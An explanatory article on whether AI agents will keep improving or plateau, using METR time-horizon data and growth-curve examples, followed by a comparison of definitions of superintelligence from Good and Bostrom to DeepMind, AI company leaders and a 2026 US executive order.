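# Will AI agents keep improving or reach a plateau, and what counts as superintelligence?

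## What does it mean to say that AI will plateau or improve without bound?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly during the 2020s, and researchers disagree about where this will lead. Some expect AI systems to improve until they far exceed people at nearly every kind of mental work. This is called superintelligence, though the word has no agreed definition. Others expect progress to slow or stop, either overall or in certain kinds of work. Each prediction includes several claims, and someone can accept some and reject others.

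Recent results offer evidence for both sides. According to the philosopher Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. The same month METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). One of METR's tasks required models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that the same system can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others.

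### How AI agents work

The dispute is mostly about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these tools include memory, a web browser and access to a computer, and that developers use the term "scaffolding" for the software that connects them to the model. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program reads the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again. It continues until the fault is gone or its budget runs out.

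Developers build the underlying model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and other material, predicting at each point what comes next. After a wrong prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the right continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and continues text well, but does not reliably carry out tasks.

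The next stage is post-training, and its most important part for agents is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, for example by running tests on the code, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Because no person has to judge each attempt, developers can do this on a vast scale in mathematics and programming. The method is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. Much of the disagreement about plateaus comes from this difference between tasks.

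A finished model also performs better with more computing at the time of use. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a longer chain lets them split a problem into parts and compare alternative answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results for a model called s1, whose scores in competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose substantially when researchers let it compute for longer. An agent's level of ability therefore depends partly on how much computing it is given. Progress from one source can also stop while progress from another continues. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

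### Three claims about continued improvement

The sentence "AI will keep improving" can mean that AI's ability has no upper limit, which is probably false if taken literally. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes a continuum of machine intelligence with a theoretical endpoint, and adds that physics and the theory of computation constrain any real system. However, an upper limit does not by itself rule out endless improvement. No computer can run the ideal agent at the end of the continuum, so real systems can only approach it from below. A quantity can rise forever without reaching its limit, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 does in approaching 1.

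A more modest reading is that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything. This would be true even if AI plateaued somewhat above the best human experts. In the fastest trajectory of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

The pace claim is that progress will continue at roughly its present speed for some years more. Evidence for it comes from inputs as well as results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the computing power behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Genewein and colleagues consider it credible that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, will grow a further thousandfold by the end of the decade. Neither figure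 shows how much the extra computing would improve AI's abilities.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Progress could continue at its present pace until 2030 and then stop, with agents still behind people at a good deal of work. Or it could slow sharply next year and AI could still pass the human level in 2080. Endless improvement in mathematics would not imply skill in negotiation. The one logical link is that if ability at every kind of task can grow without limit, and development never stops, AI will eventually pass the human level, though we can't infer when.

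### Four kinds of plateau

"Plateau" is just as ambiguous. In its strictest sense, it means a level that AI does not exceed however much computing power, data or research people add.

People who predict a plateau often mean only that growth will slow. Even so, the difference in outcome can be enormous. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Newsroom America puts its doubling time at four months. At that rate, the horizon would be 4,096 times as long after four years. If it doubled every two years instead, it would be only 4 times as long. Both paths are exponential growth, but many people would call the slower one a plateau.

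Progress could also come to a partial halt, stopping in some kinds of task and continuing in others. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but he doubts that economically valuable superhuman abilities will follow outside mathematics and coding (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026).

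Finally, practical usefulness could stop growing while test scores rise. There is already some evidence for a weaker claim, that usefulness is growing more slowly than test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, with figures from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure still grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations.

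Conversely, if ability stopped rising today, usefulness could keep growing for a while, because firms would find new ways to build existing models into their work and because running them gets cheaper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes this point about scientific output, and the Government Office for Science makes it about products. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars in computing now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

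The table sets the claims against the plateaus.

| | Ceiling | Slowdown | Partial halt | Halt in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit claim | Contradictory, unless AI only approaches the ceiling without end | Compatible | Compatible if the claim covers only the other tasks | Compatible if "ability" means test scores |
| Human-level claim | Compatible if the ceiling lies above the human level | Compatible, with a later date | Compatible if the stalled tasks are few, or stall above the human level | Compatible on tests, doubtful in real work |
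| Pace claim | Compatible if the ceiling is still some years off | Compatible only if the slowdown comes later | Compatible on a measure that leaves out the stalled tasks | Compatible if test scores set the pace |

Predictions about whether AI will plateau rarely contradict each other outright. Someone who predicts a plateau, meaning a slowdown, and someone who predicts superhuman AI without giving a date can both be right.

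### Shapes of growth

Arguments about pace use four shapes of growth. In the table, *x* is the quantity that grows, *r* is a constant and *L* is a ceiling.

| Shape | Rate at which *x* grows | Values in successive periods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *r* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Exponential | *r* × *x* | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Hyperbolic | *r* × *x*² | 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 6, then infinity |
| S-shaped (logistic) | *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*L*), here with *L* = 100 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91 |

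Linear growth adds the same amount each period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage gain itself increases as the quantity grows. The row above follows the formula 6/(6 − *t*), where *t* counts the periods from zero, and its gains are 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. It trails the exponential row by a wide margin until period five, then becomes infinite in theory at period six. Mathematicians call this a "singularity", and it comes up in the AI debate because AI could speed up the research that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows such growth long before the infinite point, producing an S-shaped curve.

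An S-curve is hard to recognise early. Its first values here, 1, 2, 4 and 7, look like doubling, and the shortfall only becomes clear later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its results. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

In early 2026, researchers disagreed about whether METR's time horizons were growing exponentially. METR had fitted an exponential curve to them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same models and found that it matched the data well, with its steepest point already past, on 6 June 2025. They did this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own. Their curve nevertheless implies a ceiling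 of under five hours, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, is entirely above the implied ceiling.

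The more durable part of the paper is its account of how S-curves combine. Ge and colleagues treat ability as the product of several technologies, such as pre-training and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that if the curves take off one after another at regular intervals, the product grows exponentially at first, then rises at a declining percentage rate as the earlier technologies level off, and flattens once the last has passed its steepest point. Rapid growth can therefore last a long time even if every technique eventually levels off. Whether it continues depends on whether new techniques arrive, and an observer partway through cannot tell that from the curve.

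### The same progress on different scales

Whether an agent's progress looks like a plateau also depends on the units. Suppose the longest task the agent can complete takes a human 1 hour in the first period, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in the next four. Suppose also that a test contains equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and that the agent completes every task up to its limit and none beyond it.

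| Period | Longest task, in hours | Logarithm of the hours (base 2) | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 100% |

Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the same history is a straight line. The test score climbs and then goes flat between the fourth and fifth periods, when the agent makes its largest gain in hours.

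Real agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so their scores level off gradually. In a simple version of the curve that METR fits, an agent with a time horizon of *h* hours has an *h*/(*h* + *t*) chance of completing a task of *t* hours. As the horizon doubles repeatedly from 1 hour to 64, the average score on the same test goes from 29% to 43, 58, 71, 82, 90 and 95%. The gain per doubling shrinks from about 15 points to 5, even though the agent's horizon still doubles at each step. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them.

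METR ran into this problem itself. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most tasks behind its original time horizon took human contractors 8 hours or less. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra attributes the huge interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the same problem. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

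Equal distances on a logarithmic scale of hours don't represent equal increases in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

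The same results can also be correctly described as steady progress or as diminishing returns, depending on the chart's horizontal axis. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They attribute a factor of 1.5 to better hardware, 2.5 to larger investment and 3 to better algorithms, and round the product, 11.25, down to ten. If every tenfold increase adds ten points to some score, the score rises by a steady ten points a year when plotted against time. The curve flattens when the score is plotted against effective compute, because each additional ten points requires ten times as much compute as the last.

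Changing the scale can make any rising series bend upward, run straight or level off. But if agents stop improving altogether, no scale will show a rise. A flat line on one test may only mean that the test has run out of hard questions. So a claim that AI will plateau has to name its measure, and it should also give the period it covers and what is on the horizontal axis. "AI will hit a wall" specifies none of these. A claim that could turn out wrong is that the time horizon on METR's software tasks will take more than a year to double, on average, from now until 2030.

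### The main camps

People with what Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective" expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, surpass the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task soon afterwards, and transform the world quickly. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. "Responsible sceptics", also Williams's term, agree that AI is heading in that direction but expect slower progress and a more uneven, less powerful result. Economically minded critics think diminishing returns make a runaway acceleration unlikely. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, counts Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas among them. Others, including Lambert, expect fast progress in checkable work but no general superintelligence. A further group expects progress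 to stall in deep learning, the method behind all current leading models. Official assessments mostly do not favour any one view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little expert consensus on whether progress will stall, continue or accelerate, and the Government Office for Science attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

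## How has superintelligence been defined?

The camps disagree about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, and also about how to define it. A typical definition specifies which people the machine must outperform, on what range of tasks, and by how much. Authors have specified these differently since the 1960s. They also disagree about whether a machine can qualify by thinking faster than people, or by running as many copies that work together.

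### Early definitions

The earliest influential definition comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) used the word "ultraintelligent" rather than "superintelligent" for a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. In a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

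Good compared the machine with the cleverest person on every intellectual activity, and gave no figure for how far it must surpass that person. Since designing machines is one of these activities, a machine that surpassed people at all of them would also be better at designing machines. It could then design still better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition is broader than this argument needs, because a machine that was superb at designing machines but poor at poetry could start the same process without being ultraintelligent.

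In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. His definition left open whether the intellect was a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it was conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that they are much worse than a single brain at some things, such as holding a conversation in real time.

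David Chalmers, also a philosopher, wanted terms precise enough for a formal version of Good's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined these grades:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers then argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+ (a machine only somewhat smarter than the smartest person), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (superintelligence), unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. In his argument, AI+ starts the intelligence explosion and superintelligence is the outcome, whereas in Good's, the ultraintelligent machine starts the explosion.

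Chalmers's comparison with a mouse conveys the margin more vividly than "far" or "much", but it requires a scale on which the gap between machine and human can be compared with the gap between human and mouse. Chalmers assumed for simplicity that such a scale exists, and acknowledged that someone might deny it. He proposed judging intelligence only by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether the machine has a mind. He treated speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that only becomes faster does not reach a higher grade of intelligence.

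### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the word to a wide audience. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom, uses the best-known wording as a working definition: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The book also contains a slightly different version, in which a superintelligence must greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, instead of virtually all domains. Bostrom admitted that this was still vague, and then described three forms that a superintelligence could take.

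A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would seem so slow to such a mind that Bostrom expected it to prefer working with digital objects. Even at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

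A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Existing systems include firms, research communities and humanity as a whole, and Bostrom says that increasing the world's population by half would fall far short of this standard. His example of a collective superintelligence is the civilisation of "MegaEarth", an imagined planet with Earth's communications technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's rank, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

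This is a change from 1998, when he ruled out organisations. He also no longer required wisdom. According to the book, a superintelligent society could be brilliant at running businesses and inventing technologies but still misjudge a few of the largest risks and destroy itself.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. He compares its lead over humans to the lead humans have over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, so he attributes much of the human advantage to how the human brain is built. Other animals lack complex language, and he suggests that humans may lack similarly important abilities. A mind with one of these abilities might solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve together.

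Each form suits different work. Speed helps most with a long chain of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help when a problem splits into parts that people can solve and check separately. Quality may be the only thing that helps when every part of a problem depends on the others. Bostrom nevertheless considers the forms equivalent in one respect, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

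A machine can be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by Chalmers's. A simulation of an average person's brain that runs a million times faster than the original is a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Under Chalmers's definitions it is only AI, his term for human-level machine intelligence, because the extra speed doesn't make it more intelligent.

### The top of the "Levels of AGI"

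In *Levels of AGI* (2023, revised 2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced words like "greatly" with percentiles. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues grade a system by its performance and by its generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. From the second level upward, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison for English writing, for example, excludes people who cannot write English.

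| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A specialised system can reach the fifth level in its own field. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at that level. They reserve the term "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, for a general system at the fifth level, one that outperforms every human on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also say such a system might do things humans cannot, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

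The percentiles make the lower levels easier to test, but they can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone, and the scheme sets no minimum lead. An AI slightly better than the world's best person at each task would qualify as superintelligent, though it would fall far short of Chalmers's AI++, and probably of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Genewein and colleagues cite further work by Morris and colleagues, published in 2026, for the point that a real system's abilities may be jagged, above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

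### Outperforming a whole research field

The most detailed characterisation is also from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, released in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The comparison is with the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of ideal size. They chose this high standard partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives, since today's language models already run as many copies at once and a single ASI might consist of millions.

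They make the idea more concrete by comparing an ASI with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. That is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. At a minimum, an ASI reliably outperforms such groups. It also does the work faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to produce a better result in about one year.

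The contest tests more than speed. A simulated person running a million times faster than normal could fit 300,000 years of thought into less than four months, but would still fail if the problem required an idea they could never have. A large collection of AI copies could fail for the same reason.

The definition includes a date because people can do more as their tools, education and textbooks improve. If the human side could use any technology, it could in theory match any ASI by first building an ASI and giving it the problem, so no machine could ever qualify as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that people starting in 2010 could not build an ASI within ten years. History gives this judgment some support, since by 2020 the world's AI researchers had got only as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but made elementary mistakes in reasoning.

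In 2014, Bostrom tied the threshold for collective superintelligence to performance levels in the early twenty-first century, because humanity's combined intelligence has grown enormously since prehistory. He wrote that, by the standard of the last ice age, present-day humanity might already be approaching superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. In chess, for example, a program would meet the standard if advice from grandmasters no longer improved its play. The bar is higher than in the contest, possibly much higher, because people who use AI might have something to add long after AI had overtaken unaided experts.

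They set this definition aside because its name wrongly suggests that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking to a very powerful ASI, it would still take people to use it for results that other people find worthwhile.

Some systems fall between the two terms. An AI that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues accept this and draw no finer distinctions. They treat intelligence as a continuum, modeled on a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score, so they see little need for an exact threshold.

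### How AI companies use the word

Companies tend to use "superintelligence" more loosely, for a goal or a future product. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever applied the term to future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". This definition depends on the meaning of AGI, which is also disputed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, which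 can work separately or together. Each copy absorbs information and acts at about 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Although he avoided the word superintelligence, his description is more specific than many definitions of it. It also combines Bostrom's forms. The requirement for quality is modest, since each copy has to be better than the best human scientists but not by any stated amount. Most of the advantage comes from speed and numbers.

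Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made "personal superintelligence" his company's aim in a July 2025 letter. He described an AI that understands its users well and helps them with their goals, such as creating things or being a better friend. He contrasted it with a centrally directed superintelligence that automates all valuable work. He did not specify in the letter how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence, and "personal" describes only whom the system would serve.

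Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has used the word for something far more powerful. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported his warning in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". There is no accepted unit for measuring how many times smarter a machine is than a person, but Wang clearly meant something other than a helpful assistant in a device like the glasses mentioned in Zuckerberg's letter.

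Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's consumer AI work, introduced the company's term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 to describe very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted it to operate within limits and concentrate on particular problems, rather than have unlimited scope and a high degree of autonomy. One of his main examples was a "medical superintelligence" with expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis. This would not meet the definition used by Genewein and colleagues, who exclude systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Suleyman's definition is partly a proposal for how to build superintelligence, and he treated narrowness as a safety feature.

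### Campaigners and governments

Campaigners use the word "superintelligence" to specify what they want governments to ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The call itself does not define superintelligence, but a preamble describes AI companies' goal as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's wording, and a court or regulator would still have to decide what "significantly" and "essentially all" mean.

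The United States government has since adopted almost the same term for AI of every kind. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who agreed to a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

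Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

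The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. As Giella quotes it, the law covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. This definition doesn't compare systems with human ability, and it includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. But the order's stated reason is that today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence.

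The legal definition could still change. Stanciuc reported that the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the existing statutory definition.

Other officials have refused to adopt the name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had met, or nearly met, the high bar for superintelligence. Even federal agencies mix the terms. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down.

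The executive order complicates efforts to regulate superintelligence in the older sense. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, but under the order's definition, his proposal would outlaw spam filters. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, so capital letters and a space are the main clue that a writer means the order's definition.

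### The definitions compared

The table leaves out Meta's "personal superintelligence" because it has no threshold to compare. "Not specified" means the definition itself does not settle the point.

| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin | Do speed or numbers count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not specified |
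| Bostrom's first definition, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | "Much smarter" | Networked computers can qualify, but companies and the scientific community cannot; speed not specified |
| Chalmers's AI++, 2010 | The most intelligent human | Intelligence in general, on an assumed scale | At least the gap between that person and a mouse | Speed alone does not; numbers not specified |
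| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Humans, or the best current human minds | Virtually all domains of interest, or many very general ones | "Greatly" | Yes, speed and numbers each give a form of superintelligence |
| Top level of *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | All humans, as individuals | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead is enough | Not specified |
| Amodei's "powerful AI", 2024 | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | "Smarter", with no amount given | Yes, 10 to 100 times human speed and millions of copies |
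| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not specified |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", 2025 | Human experts, in the medical example | Mostly particular domains | Expert level, in the medical example | Not specified |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better | Yes, about ten times faster or more, and copies may work together |
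| "Human obsolescence" alternative, 2026 | The same system with a large group of humans helping | General intelligence | Human help makes virtually no difference | Not specified |
| US executive order, 2026 | Nobody | Predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set objectives | None | No |

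## Why has no definition won agreement?

Anyone who defines superintelligence must decide which tasks count and how much each matters, which people the machine has to beat and by how much, whether those people may use tools, and whether many copies of the machine count as one system. Authors have made these choices differently, and most of their choices are reasonable, but as a result some systems qualify as superintelligent under one definition and not under another.

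### Which tasks count

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but Genewein and colleagues exclude it from superintelligence because it does nothing else. Yet AlphaFold fits a category in Bostrom's 2014 book. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that the book also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one field and cannot be applied outside it.

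Both usages make sense because level and breadth of ability can vary independently. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The word "superintelligence" doesn't indicate how much of each a system needs.

Definitions that require broad ability differ on how broad it must be. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which experts estimated the chance of a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Their median estimate was 10% within two years of the first human-level machine and 75% within 30 years. A machine that greatly surpassed every human in 55% of professions and was hopeless at the rest would satisfy the survey's wording, but not a definition that requires "virtually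 all" tasks, so the 75% estimate doesn't apply to the stricter definition.

### How to weigh the tasks

Suppose a system proves famous theorems but judges research plans poorly. Whether it is better than human experts overall depends on how much weight each skill gets. The table gives invented scores for such a system, A, and for a system with more even abilities, B. A score of 100 means the system produces as much expert-quality work as a leading expert does in the same time.

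| Field | System A | System B | Equal weights | Weights by working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 180 | 110 | 25% | 10% |
| Programming | 150 | 115 | 25% | 20% |
| Research planning | 60 | 105 | 25% | 30% |
| Negotiation | 70 | 110 | 25% | 40% |

With equal weights, A scores (180 + 150 + 60 + 70) / 4 = 115, and B scores 110. Equal weights are easy to defend if there is no agreed reason to favour one field over another. But suppose the last column shows the share of working time people spend on each field. Someone interested in AI's effect on the economy could reasonably use those shares as weights. A then scores 18 + 30 + 18 + 28 = 94 and B scores 109.5, so the order reverses and A drops from above the expert level to below it.

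Moderate weights are enough to reverse the ranking. If mathematics and programming have equal weights, and the other two fields also have equal weights, A leads only when mathematics and programming together carry more than about 45% of the total. The method of averaging can also reverse the ranking. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root, penalises low scores more heavily. With equal weights, it gives A 103 and B 110.

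A definition that requires winning on "virtually all tasks" avoids averages, but it still gives some fields more weight than others, because somebody has to draw up the list of tasks. Suppose agent A beats the experts in two fields out of four, one of them mathematics. If the list divides mathematics into eight branches and A beats the experts in each, it wins on nine tasks out of eleven, or 82%, without becoming any more capable.

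Weights matter unless one system is better than another at everything. B beats the experts in all four fields, so no weighting can rank it below them. Definitions therefore disagree only about systems that are ahead in some fields and behind in others, as current AI models are.

### Which humans, and by what margin

Definitions of superintelligence differ in whether they compare AI with individuals, as Morris and colleagues do, or with organised groups, as Genewein and colleagues do. For example, a large company can design an airliner, but no individual could do it alone. An AI that designs airliners would therefore surpass the best individual but only match an organised group.

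It is easier to compare a machine with individuals than with groups, since a tester can recruit a few experts and give them the same problems. But a comparison with groups is closer to what people usually fear or hope for from superintelligence, because companies, armies and research fields already do much that no individual can.

Whether definitions compare AI with ordinary people or with the best also matters. In Milmo and Kerr's *‘It’s missing something’*, Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who used to work at DeepMind, narrowly defined AGI as reaching at least the 80th percentile of human performance on 80% of economically relevant digital tasks. A system could meet that definition even if a fifth of people did better at a typical task and it fell short of the standard on a fifth of the tasks.

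Some authors require only that the machine be better than people, and others that it be "far" better. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces such words with a statistical test. For each family of tasks, the tester averages the difference in quality between the machine's work and a group of experts' work, then divides by the standard error, a measure of how much the average could vary by chance. The machine must pass a threshold in every family tested. One suggested threshold is 2, or about 95% confidence.

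This is precise, but it measures how sure the tester is of the lead, not its size. Suppose the machine leads by one point on average, with a standard deviation of ten points across tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1, and the machine fails with a result of 1. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, and the same machine passes with a result of 2. A tester could therefore make a machine with a tiny lead meet this part of the definition by adding more tasks.

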